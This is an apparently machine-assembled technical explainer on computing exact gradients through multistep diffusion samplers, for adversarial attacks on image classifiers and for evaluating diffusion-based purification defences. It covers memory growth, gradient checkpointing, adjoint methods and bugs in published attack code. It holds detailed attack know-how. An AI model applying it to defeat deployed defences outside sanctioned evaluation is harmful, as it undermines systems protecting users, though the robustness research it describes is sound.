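# Computing gradients through multistep diffusion samplers in adversarial optimization

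## What is being differentiated, and why does memory run out?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, usually without a person noticing anything odd. For an image classifier, the alteration can be as small as a few brightness levels per pixel. An attacker who can inspect the classifier finds such changes by differentiating its loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel shows whether to raise or lower that pixel's value to increase the loss.

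Since 2023, some attacks have placed a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, between the variables the attacker adjusts and the classifier the attacker wants to fool. The derivative of the classifier's output with respect to those variables then has to pass through every step the diffusion model takes to produce its image. The formula for this derivative fits on one line, but computing it in the ordinary way can use up the memory of a large graphics card after a handful of steps.

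### Gradient attacks and the DDIM step

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its label, $f$ for the classifier and $\ell$ for the loss. The attack starts at or near $x$ and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big[\,x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^{k}}\,\ell(f(x^{k}),y)\,\big].$$

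Each iteration moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then pulls the image back so that no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that Madry's team used between 7 and 100 iterations. Each iteration needs a forward pass through the classifier and a backward pass to get the gradient, which together take little compute.

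A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, developers mix a clean image $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the time step $t$ rises, so that a late $z_t$ is nearly pure noise. In Stable Diffusion $z_0$ is a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns back into pixels. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, usually a U-Net, learns to predict the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and often a text prompt. To generate an image, a procedure called the sampler starts from a noise latent $z_T$ and calls this one network repeatedly.

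Many attacks use the sampler that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced under the name DDIM. It needs no change to the training and produces good images 10 to 50 times faster than the random, many-step sampler it replaced. In its usual form it is also deterministic: the same noise latent always gives the same image. A DDIM step calls the network once for a noise prediction $e_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, uses it to make an estimate $\hat z_0$ of the clean image, then adds the same predicted noise back at a slightly lower level:

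$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\big(z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,e_t\big), \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,e_t .$$

When the sampler skips time steps for speed, $t-1$ means the next step it visits. $T$ below counts only the steps it takes.

### One derivative, two uses

Attackers need the derivative of this procedure in two situations. In one, the attacker uses the sampler to make the adversarial image. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind, called ACA. It runs DDIM approximately in reverse on a photograph to find a noise latent that regenerates it, then adjusts the latent until the regenerated picture fools the classifier. ACA lets each coordinate of the latent change only by a small amount and updates the latent by the sign of an accumulated gradient, much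 as PGD does with pixels. Because the changes go through the generator, they appear as altered texture, colour or shape, with little of the grainy noise that PGD leaves.

In the other situation, the defender uses the sampler. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) proposed DiffPure, a defence that adds a moderate amount of noise to each incoming image, denoises it with a diffusion model and then passes it to the classifier. The noise masks the adversarial pattern, and the denoising restores a natural image. To judge such a defence fairly, a tester has to attack the whole pipeline, including the purifier, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the image before purification.

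The two uses can also overlap. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) runs PGD on pixels but computes the loss on a noised and denoised copy of the image. Here the attacker uses the purifier so that the result looks natural and survives purification. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacks detectors that run DDIM in reverse as part of testing whether an image is AI-generated, which again puts a chain of network calls between the pixels and the detector's output.

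In all these cases the chain rule gives the same kind of product. Let $J_t = \partial z_{t-1}/\partial z_t$ be the Jacobian of one step, the matrix of derivatives of the step's outputs with respect to its inputs. For an attacker who optimizes the noise latent,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0}\,J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T .$$

The factor on the left covers the classifier and, for latent models, the decoder. Attacking a purifier adds a constant factor of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ at the right end, because the defender multiplies the image by that amount when adding noise. In this case the chain runs only from the noise level the defender chose, which is usually well short of pure noise.

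### The Jacobian of a single step

The two halves of the DDIM step collapse into one short formula, because both use the same noise prediction. Collecting terms, as Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, do for their own attack, gives

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t), \qquad a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

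Differentiating with respect to $z_t$ is then immediate:

$$J_t = a_t I + b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}.$$

Each step contributes the identity matrix scaled by $a_t$ plus the denoising network's Jacobian scaled by $b_t$. Since $\bar\alpha$ increases during denoising, $a_t$ is always above 1 and $b_t$ is always negative. The identity term stretches every direction slightly, and the network term counteracts this stretching.

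The network term can change the step Jacobian substantially even when its coefficient is small. Suppose a step takes $\bar\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6, so that $a_t$ is about 1.095 and $b_t$ about −0.142. For a model trained on a single image, a perfect network has the Jacobian $I/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, here 1.414 times the identity. The step Jacobian is then 1.095 − 0.201, or 0.894 times the identity, so the network term turns a stretch of about 10% into a shrinkage of about 10%. Over all the steps to a noise-free image, the product of these Jacobians is zero, because the model produces the same image whatever noise it starts from. The product of the identity parts alone telescopes to $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, which Chen and colleagues put at about 14.58 for Stable Diffusion. Their "skip gradient" substitutes this value for the entire product. A real model falls somewhere between these extremes,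 and where it falls varies with direction.

Stochastic samplers take steps of the same form but with different coefficients. They also add fresh noise at each step, which counts as a constant when differentiating if the backward pass uses the same noise as the forward pass.

Nobody builds these matrices. At 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 entries, so one $J_t$ would have some 268 million. Backpropagation carries a single row vector $v$, starting from $\partial\ell/\partial z_0$, and updates it step by step:

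$$v \;\leftarrow\; v J_t \;=\; a_t v + b_t\, v\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}.$$

Computing $a_t v$ only requires multiplying $v$ by a scalar. The other term requires a backward pass through the whole U-Net at the exact $z_t$ that the sampler visited, and this pass uses nearly all the memory.

### What backpropagation keeps

A backward pass needs values computed during the forward pass. For example, the slope of a nonlinear activation depends on its input. The sampler runs from step $T$ down to step 1, and the backward pass goes through the steps in the opposite order. The internal values from each network call must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that call, so by the end of sampling, memory holds the values from every step. The software treats a 50-step sampler as a single network 50 times as deep as the U-Net, with the same weights reused at each step.

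That gives a simple formula for the peak,

$$M(T) \approx M_0 + T\,m,$$

where $M_0$ holds the weights, the classifier and other fixed items, and $m$ is what one network call leaves behind. The weights count once. The stored values, which programmers call activations, count $T$ times.

How much data a network call leaves in memory depends partly on the software. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, found that PyTorch, the framework behind much of this research, saves more during a forward pass than the mathematics requires. A convolution computes $Z = W * X + b$. Its derivative with respect to the input $X$ involves only the weights $W$, and its derivative with respect to the weights involves $X$. An attacker never changes the weights, so the software could discard $X$, but PyTorch 2.2.1 kept it. On the classifier ResNet-101,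 with a batch of 64 images, peak memory was 7.83 GiB whether they requested gradients for every weight, as in training, or only for the input, as in an attack.

The replacement layers cut the attacker's memory use by a third, to 5.24 GiB. This reduction is useful, but it only lowers $m$. Memory still grows with $T$ because activation functions, normalization and attention are nonlinear and must still save some values for the backward pass.

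They also measured memory use without gradients. In a test network made only of convolutions, each layer's input took 512 MiB. With all gradients on, memory use rose by that amount per layer. With gradients off, it levelled out at three times that amount, however deep the network, because the software could discard each input after use. This is why a graphics card can generate images in 50 steps but run out of memory when computing the gradient through five.

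Published measurements on diffusion models roughly support this. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* that a 2 GB model for 256 by 256 images needed up to 25 GB when they tracked the gradient through five denoising steps. They used no classifier. The loss at the end of their chain was the diffusion model's own training loss, which takes one more network call. Subtracting the 2 GB of weights leaves 23 GB for six calls, or nearly 4 GB each. At that rate, 50 steps would need about 200 GB.

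Xue and colleagues worked on a single RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of memory. Their attack used about 18 GB with two denoising steps and about 20 GB with three, while a version that leaves the diffusion model out of the backward pass used about 4 GB. Relative to that version, the first two steps added an average of about 7 GB each, and the third added only about 2 GB. The figures are rounded peaks from two settings, so they are better evidence of how much memory the attack needs overall than of how much each step adds. Xue and colleagues name GPU memory as the reason the number of denoising steps "cannot be too large".

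Pan and colleagues say that memory use grows approximately linearly with the number of steps. Their attack on Stable Diffusion 2.0 by default perturbs the latent 20 steps from the end of a 50-step schedule. Its memory use peaked at 37.9 GB with ordinary backpropagation and at 13.1 GB after they redesigned the sampler so that the backward pass could reconstruct its states. They say earlier attacks commonly perturbed only the last few steps because of memory limits. Elsewhere in the paper they give another reason, avoiding exploding gradients, which Yang and colleagues also raise as a concern. A product of many matrices can grow or shrink geometrically, and adding memory does not prevent this. Pan and colleagues wrongly list ACA among the attacks that store the whole chain. Chen and colleagues did run into "memory overflow" from $T$ accumulated computation graphs, but they responded by not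 differentiating the chain at all.

On the defence side, Nie and colleagues also report that memory grows linearly with the number of network evaluations. They note that this had led earlier work on purification defences to use weaker tests, with black-box attacks (which use no gradients from the defended system) or approximate gradients. The defence paper *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still calls the exact gradient impossible to compute. It counts 100 network calls in one attack iteration against DiffPure and limits itself to at most ten per iteration on ImageNet. "Impossible" is too strong, because an attacker can discard the activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. This roughly doubles the computation but makes memory almost independent of the step count, as *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable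 to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports for diffusion models that clean up audio.

### Run time is a separate cost

Solving the memory problem does not make the attack fast. Every time the attacker changes the latent or the image, the old trajectory is out of date and the sampler has to run again from the start. In ACA, for example, each attack iteration begins with a complete denoising run from the newly perturbed latent. With $K$ attack iterations and $T$ steps, an exact gradient requires $KT$ forward passes through the denoising network and as many backward passes. For one image, ten iterations through a 50-step sampler require 500 of each. Because the steps have to happen in order, extra processors do little to shorten a single run, though they do let the attacker work on more images at once.

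Text-guided models need even more memory. ACA follows Stable Diffusion's default, which predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and then extrapolates from the two predictions.

Randomness further increases the computation required. DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the gradient from one run is specific to that run's noise, and an attacker who follows it may overfit to that noise. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). With 40 attack iterations, ten runs per iteration and 100 network calls per run, a single image requires 40,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes. Peak memory need not rise, since the attacker can do the runs one after another and keep only the running sum of the gradients.

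Reducing memory does not reduce running time by the same proportion. When Xue and colleagues dropped the diffusion model from the backward pass, memory for the two-step attack fell from about 18 GB to 4 GB, but time per image fell only from 8 seconds to 4 because the forward runs were still needed. Yang and colleagues similarly note that the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation along the trajectory, keeps memory constant but does not change the time complexity.

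### Guidance at each step

There is a way to use a classifier's gradient with a diffusion model and never meet the long chain. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, let the sampler take an ordinary step and then nudge the result towards a wrong label $y_a$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$x^{*}_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g_{t-1}, \qquad g_{t-1} = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)\,\big|_{x = x_{t-1}},$$

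where $\sigma_t$ is the noise scale of the step, $s$ sets the strength of the nudge and $p_f$ is the probability the classifier assigns. The gradient goes back through the classifier and stops at $x_{t-1}$. The denoising network only ever runs forwards, the software can discard the classifier's activations after each nudge, and memory stays flat for any number of steps. AdvDiff can also repeat the whole process, adding the classifier's gradient at the finished image directly to the starting noise. That sends information from the end of the chain to its beginning, again without differentiating anything in between.

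Dai and colleagues present this as an improvement in its own right. They argue that a latent shifted by PGD no longer resembles the random draws the generator was trained on, so the images get worse. They make the case mainly with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator with a much smaller latent space, and then extend it to diffusion attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, places several other attacks in the same family, including one that reweights every DDIM step by the classifier's score.

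Guidance, however, solves a different problem. An attack through the sampler looks for a small change to a particular latent or image that raises the loss on the final output, whereas guidance samples a new image from a distribution shifted towards images the classifier gets wrong. Its gradient at step $t$ measures how the classifier responds to the current, partly noisy state, and the remaining steps may undo the update or change its effect. Guidance also can't test a purification defence, because the attacker controls only the input image and has no access to the defender's sampler while it runs.

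Classifiers also give biased predictions on half-noisy states because they have mostly learned from clean images, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. Training a noise-tolerant classifier would take more computation, and its predictions might differ from those of the real target. They instead give the classifier an estimate of the finished image, blended with the original so that it looks cleaner. They also keep a gradient for the whole trajectory alongside the step-by-step guidance, reasoning that early steps determine an image's structure and late ones its detail. That gradient again involves the product of $T$ Jacobians, and their two versions of the attack handle it differently. One recomputes activations, and the other skips the product.

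## How does gradient checkpointing recover the exact gradient?

Recomputing activations gives the same derivative as storing them because the backward pass works on one step at a time. To multiply the row vector $v$ by $J_t$, it needs only the internal values of the network call at step $t$. Those values depend only on $z_t$, the step number, the prompt if there is one, and sometimes the random noise of that step. An attacker who has saved $z_t$ can therefore recompute them when the backward pass reaches step $t$. This method is called gradient checkpointing, and the saved states are the checkpoints. The usual reference is *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) by Tianqi Chen and colleagues.

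### The algorithm

One denoising step is $z_{t-1} = g_t(z_t, n_t)$, where $n_t$ is the noise a stochastic sampler adds (standard DDIM adds none). Computing the gradient takes two passes along the trajectory.

1. Switch gradient tracking off. For $t = T, \dots, 1$, save $z_t$ and either $n_t$ or the random seed that produced it, then compute $z_{t-1}$. The software discards the activations of each call as it goes.
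2. Switch tracking on, run the decoder and the classifier on $z_0$, and compute $v = \partial \ell/\partial z_0$. Free the memory this used.
3. For $t = 1, \dots, T$, load $z_t$ and run that single step again with tracking on, which gives $\tilde z_{t-1} = g_t(z_t, n_t)$ together with all its activations.
4. Form the number $q = \sum_i v_i\, \tilde z_{t-1,i}$, treating $v$ as a constant. Differentiate $q$ with respect to $z_t$, put the result in place of $v$, free the activations, and go on to the next $t$.

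Step 4 works because the derivative of the scalar $q$ with respect to $z_t$ is exactly $vJ_t$, so standard automatic differentiation can compute the vector-Jacobian product. After the last pass, $v$ has been multiplied by every Jacobian in the product $J_1 J_2\cdots J_T$, so it equals $\partial\ell/\partial z_T$. When the target is a purifier, multiplying $v$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ gives the gradient with respect to the clean input.

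In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) apply gradient checkpointing to Stable Diffusion. To study classifiers, they adjust the noise latent until the generated image makes two classifiers disagree or strongly activates a chosen neuron. This requires the same derivative an attacker needs. They say good images take at least 20 DDIM steps, which is already too many to hold in memory, and they use 25 in the disagreement experiments. Each checkpointed unit contains the DDIM update and both noise predictions, with and without the prompt. They also optimize a separate text conditioning for each step, and compute its derivative from the same recomputed step. Fifteen rounds of optimization at 25 steps require 750 noise predictions, and the software runs each one forwards twice and backwards once.

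### What stays in memory

Stable Diffusion's latent, a 4 × 64 × 64 array, takes 64 KB in 32-bit numbers, so the states of a 50-step run take about 3 MB. The activations take far more memory. Pan and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 2.0 used 24.8 GB less once its backward pass no longer had to hold the activations of 20 steps at the same time. If the new version holds one step's activations, the other 19 steps took about 1.3 GB each, roughly 20,000 times the size of a saved state.

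Peak memory becomes

$$M(T) \approx M_0 + m + T s,$$

where $m$ is still what one step leaves behind and $s$ is the size of a saved state. Papers call this constant memory, or $\mathcal{O}(1)$, and leave out $Ts$. For a single latent that is harmless, since even 1,000 steps add only about 65 MB. But $s$ also grows with the resolution and with the number of images or random copies in a batch. A 256 by 256 colour image takes 768 KB, so a purifier that works on pixels for 150 steps, with eight random copies in parallel, needs about 0.94 GB for its states alone.

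Saving the noise as well as the states would double the storage needed. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) saves both, but moves the states from the graphics card to main memory. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) saves the states and a random seed, which it uses to regenerate the noise.

### Where to put the checkpoints

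The attacker could also save fewer states. With a checkpoint every $k$ steps, the backward pass rebuilds $k$ steps together, and memory above $M_0$ is about

$$\frac{T}{k}\,s + k\,m, \qquad \text{smallest at } k = \sqrt{Ts/m}.$$

In an ordinary deep network, a layer's output is about as large as the other values the layer stores, so $s \approx m$ and the best spacing is $\sqrt{T}$. This square-root schedule, associated with Tianqi Chen and colleagues, reduces memory from $Tm$ to about $2\sqrt{T}\,m$ and requires one extra forward pass.

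In a diffusion sampler, by contrast, the latent passed between steps is tiny compared with the activations inside a step. With $m/s$ around 20,000 and $T = 50$, the formula gives $k = 0.05$. The nearest usable spacing is 1, which means a checkpoint at every step. A square-root schedule with $k = 7$ would hold about 9 GB of activations instead of 1.3 GB, and it would save no computation, because every step runs forwards twice under both schedules. Wider spacing would reduce memory use only beyond about 20,000 steps.

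Checkpoints can also go between the blocks of the U-Net. Used alone, they reduce the memory each call retains, but the sampler still stores $T$ sets of block outputs, so memory still grows substantially with every step. They are useful when a single call doesn't fit in GPU memory. The attacker can then checkpoint both the sampler steps and the blocks within the step being reconstructed. This adds a third forward run. The first computes the states, the second computes the block outputs, and the third computes the activations inside each block.

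### Kang's segment-wise algorithm

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, brought this technique to attacks on purification under the name "segment-wise forwarding-backwarding". They save the states of the noising run and of the denoising run, rebuild one step, pass the gradient through it with the same inner-product device, release the memory and move on. They measured it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images, in batches of 16 on a card with 49,140 MB:

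| Diffusion steps | Ordinary backpropagation, memory (MB) | Time (s) | Segment-wise, memory (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,491 | 0.45 | 2,773 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 23,735 | 0.83 | 2,731 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 32,905 | 1.25 | 2,805 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 38,771 | 1.80 | 2,819 | 1.82 |
| 30 | does not fit | – | 2,884 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | does not fit | – | 3,941 | 85.81 |

Between 5 and 20 steps, ordinary backpropagation uses about 1.6 GB more memory for each added step, so 1,000 steps would need about 1.6 TB. The segment-wise version uses about 1.1 MB more per step between 30 and 1,000 steps. This growth is the linear term. Sixteen images take 192 KB, so saving them for both runs takes 384 KB per step, about a third of the growth. Saved noise and other buffers could account for the rest.

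Du and colleagues devote an appendix to whether Kang and colleagues' segment-wise method differs from checkpointing. They grant that the mechanisms are similar, but argue that the segment-wise method avoids applying the chain rule step by step and does not yield a true gradient. This misdescribes the published algorithm. Kang and colleagues write out the chain rule for one step, and their pseudo-code applies it at every step, as Du and colleagues' own pseudo-code does.

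Part of the disagreement is about the loss. Kang and colleagues add a "deviated-reconstruction" term, which rewards the attacker for driving the denoised states away from the noised states at the same noise levels. This changes the function the attacker differentiates, but the backward sweep can still compute its exact gradient by adding the extra term's local derivative to $v$ at each state. An exact gradient does not establish that the extra term improves the attack.

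The objection to Kang and colleagues' code is stronger. Du and colleagues found that the code uses the adjoint method to compute gradients for DiffPure-style defences, which treat denoising as a continuous-time equation, and Kassis and colleagues say the same. The evidence is weaker for defences with discrete steps. The excerpt that Du and colleagues present as an approximation applies the noising formula to the input and takes an inner product with the incoming gradient, which gives the exact derivative of the noising stage. The excerpt does not show how the code handles the denoising steps. So the paper describes checkpointing at every step, but some of the results published as DiffAttack (Kang) do not come from that algorithm.

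### The extra computation

Let a forward call cost $F$ and a backward call $B$. Ordinary backpropagation costs $T(F+B)$ and checkpointing costs $T(2F+B)$, a ratio of

$$\frac{2F+B}{F+B} = 1 + \frac{F}{F+B}.$$

In training, the backward pass computes derivatives for both the weights and the inputs. This takes roughly $2F$ of compute, where $F$ is the compute for one forward pass, so checkpointing increases the total by about a third. An attack needs only the input derivatives, which take roughly $F$, so checkpointing increases the total by about half. Ten attack iterations through a 50-step sampler need 1,000 forward calls with checkpointing instead of 500.

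Reported overheads vary around this estimate. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* reports that run time roughly doubled for a sampler with 25 steps. Du and colleagues also saw run time double when they timed one image on an energy-based defence, which purifies by taking many small noisy steps downhill on a learned energy function. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while checkpointing reached 1,500. By the formula, recomputation alone always less than doubles the total, but Du and colleagues' method also moves every state to main memory and back, which takes time that the formula leaves out.

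Kang and colleagues' table shows almost no overhead, with times differing by less than 3%. They say this is because the backward pass takes much longer than the forward pass, but if it took twice as long, recomputing the forward pass would still lengthen the backward pass by half. The times would agree if the figures for ordinary backpropagation include the forward run that builds the graph, while those for the segment-wise method leave out its first, graph-free run. Both columns would then measure one forward and one backward run.

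Timings from Kassis and colleagues are more useful for planning an attack. On a 40 GB A100, purifying one ImageNet-size image took about 7 seconds and a full attack iteration took about 16. With eight random copies in parallel, the times were 25 and 75 seconds. An iteration therefore takes about two to three times as long as running the defence alone, close to the factor of three expected from the count when $B = F$.

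Du and colleagues used 100 iterations, 20 random copies and 100 denoising steps in their attack, which makes 400,000 forward and 200,000 backward evaluations per image. They report that this kind of attack took 18 minutes per image and that a complete experiment took nine days. Checkpointing made the experiment possible on their workstations, whose graphics cards had only 12 GB of memory each.

When the defence is random, the memory that checkpointing frees can be used to process noisy copies of an image in parallel, which recovers some of the time spent on recomputation. Kassis and colleagues fit 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image on the A100 at once. Computing one gradient averaged over all of them took about 53 seconds, against 17 seconds for a single copy, which is about 41 times faster than running the copies one after another. At ImageNet size, only eight copies fit and the speedup is much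 smaller.

### When the rebuilt step is the wrong step

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if rerunning a step reproduces the first run and the software tracks every path from the input to the loss. Kassis and colleagues report problems in every checkpointing implementation they examined from earlier attacks on purifiers. They replace these with DiffGrad, the gradient module of their DiffBreak toolkit. They also measured the gradient error caused by several of the faults, as a fraction of the correct gradient's length. Each measurement used a single CIFAR-10 image, so these are individual examples rather than averages.

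Mismatched time steps affect defences that use a continuous-time solver. The popular library torchsde converts the starting time into a PyTorch tensor and repeatedly subtracts the step size from it. Checkpointing code that does the same subtraction with ordinary Python numbers rounds differently, so it calls the network at slightly different times during the backward pass. The gradient error grew with the length of the run. It passed 90% by a starting time of 0.03 and reached 100% with 100 steps from 0.1, DiffPure's starting time for CIFAR-10.

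Kassis and colleagues infer from this that the faulty gradient is almost at right angles to the correct one, but the size of the error does not establish the angle. A zero vector has an error of 100%, and so does a vector of the correct length pointing 60 degrees away. The amount of damage from rounding is also surprising, because a network's output should barely change when the time shifts by a millionth. The code may convert the time into a whole-number index somewhere, or use it to decide when to stop, so that a tiny discrepancy changes an entire step. A DDIM attack that reads its time steps from one fixed list of integers avoids the problem.

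In a plain purifier, recomputing a step from its saved state gives the right derivative even if the noise is different, because the noise is an added constant and $J_t$ depends on $z_t$ but not on $n_t$. The rebuilt $\tilde z_{t-1}$ will be wrong, but this does no harm if the next rebuild starts from its own saved state. When a checkpoint covers several steps, the derivatives can be wrong because the later steps in the segment start from the wrong state. They can also be wrong when a step uses random numbers in some other way, as some guided defences do. DiffGrad therefore records the randomness and replays it.

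The GPU library cuDNN can introduce a subtler kind of randomness, because it may choose a different convolution routine for the second run. Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of about 0.007% from this, which fell to exactly zero when they forced the library to be deterministic. An error this small is negligible for most purposes, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so the error can flip the update for pixels whose gradient is close to zero.

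Guidance terms cause a more serious fault. GDMP, a guided purification defence, pulls every denoising step back towards the original input $x$ by following the gradient of a distance between $x$ and the current state. The input now reaches the output by two routes, through the noisy starting state and through the guide at each step. With $v_t = \partial\ell/\partial z_t$, the full gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,v_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{t-1}\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial x},$$

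where $\partial g_t/\partial x$ holds $z_t$ fixed. Basic checkpointing code returns only the first term. Even that term is wrong if the software treats the guidance as a constant, since the pull also depends on $z_t$ and so belongs in $J_t$. The guidance is itself a derivative, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software does not track unless told to.

On GDMP, the relative error exceeded $10^4$ at the defence's own setting of 36 steps, so the incomplete gradient was far larger than the correct one, as well as wrong in direction. MimicDiffusion is the extreme case because it starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its whole gradient runs through the sum, so code that omits the sum gives the attacker no gradient, which helps explain why the defence had reported more than 92% robust accuracy. An unguided purifier has no such terms, and neither does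 an attack that optimizes only the noise latent, provided the prompt and other conditioning stay fixed.

The remaining fault involves a surrogate process, a shorter denoising run that the attacker uses in place of the real one to compute gradients. Using the surrogate for both the forward and backward passes gives the exact gradient of the shorter process. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code of DiffHammer, another attack on purifiers, mixes the two processes. It runs the defence in fine steps and saves those states, then rebuilds coarse steps from them in the backward pass. A coarse step from one saved state does not land on the next saved state, so the steps do not form a single trajectory, and the result is the gradient of neither process. With coarse steps twice as long as the fine ones, as in DiffHammer, the relative error was about 100%. DiffHammer's appendix discloses the surrogate,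 yet Kassis and colleagues list one of DiffHammer's results as a full-gradient attack in their comparison.

They also identify a problem that is not a coding error, which is averaging the gradient over too few random copies. Earlier attacks usually used 10 to 20, but on their test image repeated estimates kept getting closer together until about 64. An attacker can therefore compute the exact gradient for every copy and still get a noisy estimate of the average. This affects any defence that draws fresh noise, but not a deterministic sampler.

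Two tests that take little compute catch most of these faults. Kassis and colleagues compare every rebuilt $\tilde z_{t-1}$ with the state saved during the original sampling run and require an exact match. This immediately reveals a wrong time, different noise or a coarser step, but not a missing guidance route, because cutting a gradient path leaves the forward values unchanged. To detect a missing route, the attacker can compare the checkpointed gradient with ordinary backpropagation on a run short enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues report that their checkpointed gradient agreed with the exact gradient to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$. However, a short run is a poor test for timing errors, which build up with length, so an attack on a guided, continuous-time defence needs both tests.

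## What do adjoint methods save, and what error do they add?

Checkpointing keeps every state the sampler visits and recomputes only the activations, while adjoint methods recompute the states as well. They treat the sampler as a numerical solution of a differential equation. The attacker starts from the finished image and solves that equation back towards the noise, together with a second equation whose solution is the gradient. Memory use therefore doesn't depend on the number of steps. However, the recovered states differ slightly from the ones the sampler visited, so the result only approximates the exact gradient.

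### The backward equation

A change of variables shows which equation DDIM solves. Write $y = z/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ for the rescaled state and $\rho = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha}$ for the ratio of noise to signal, which falls almost to zero during denoising. Dividing the DDIM step by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ gives

$$y_{t-1} = y_t + (\rho_{t-1}-\rho_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t).$$

This is Euler's method, which takes the slope at the current point and follows it in a straight line to the next. The slope comes from

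$$\frac{dy}{d\rho} = E(y,\rho),$$

where $E(y,\rho)$ is the network's noise prediction at the corresponding state and time step. Researchers call this equation the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). The more steps DDIM takes, the closer it comes to the exact solution.

The adjoint state $w(\rho) = \partial\ell/\partial y(\rho)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the state at each point of the trajectory. It plays the part that the row vector $v$ plays in backpropagation. To find its equation, let the sampler take a tiny step from $\rho$ to $\rho-\delta$. The state changes by $-\delta E$, so the chain rule gives

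$$w(\rho) \approx w(\rho-\delta)\Big(I-\delta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\Big).$$

Subtracting $w(\rho-\delta)$, dividing by $\delta$ and letting $\delta$ shrink to zero leaves

$$\frac{dw}{d\rho} = -\,w\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial y}.$$

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), by Ricky Chen and colleagues, brought this construction into deep learning. At the clean end of the trajectory, the attacker knows $y$ and gets $w$ by differentiating through the decoder and classifier. The attacker then solves both equations up to the starting noise level. Each backward step calls the network once, using the output to update $y$ and a backward pass through the same call to update $w$. The software can then discard the activations. Dividing the final $w$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ gives $\partial\ell/\partial z_T$.

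Adjoint methods use far less memory than ordinary backpropagation. They save little over checkpointing every step, since they only avoid storing the checkpointed states, which take up a few megabytes for a single latent. They also save no time over checkpointing if they take as many steps backwards as the sampler took forwards, because both methods then run the network forwards twice and backwards once per step.

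### Where the error comes from

Suppose the sampler took an Euler step from noise level $\rho$ to a lower level $\rho'$ and landed at $y' = y-(\rho-\rho')E(y,\rho)$. Undoing this step exactly requires $E(y,\rho)$, but the attacker has only $y'$. The backward solver uses $E(y',\rho')$ instead and arrives at a state $\hat y$ that misses the original by

$$\hat y - y = (\rho-\rho')\,\big[E(y',\rho')-E(y,\rho)\big].$$

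For small steps, this error shrinks roughly with the square of the step length. It also accumulates, because each later step starts from an inaccurate state, and the solver evaluates the network's Jacobian at those inaccurate states. Running DDIM in reverse on a photograph recovers its noise latent only approximately for the same reason.

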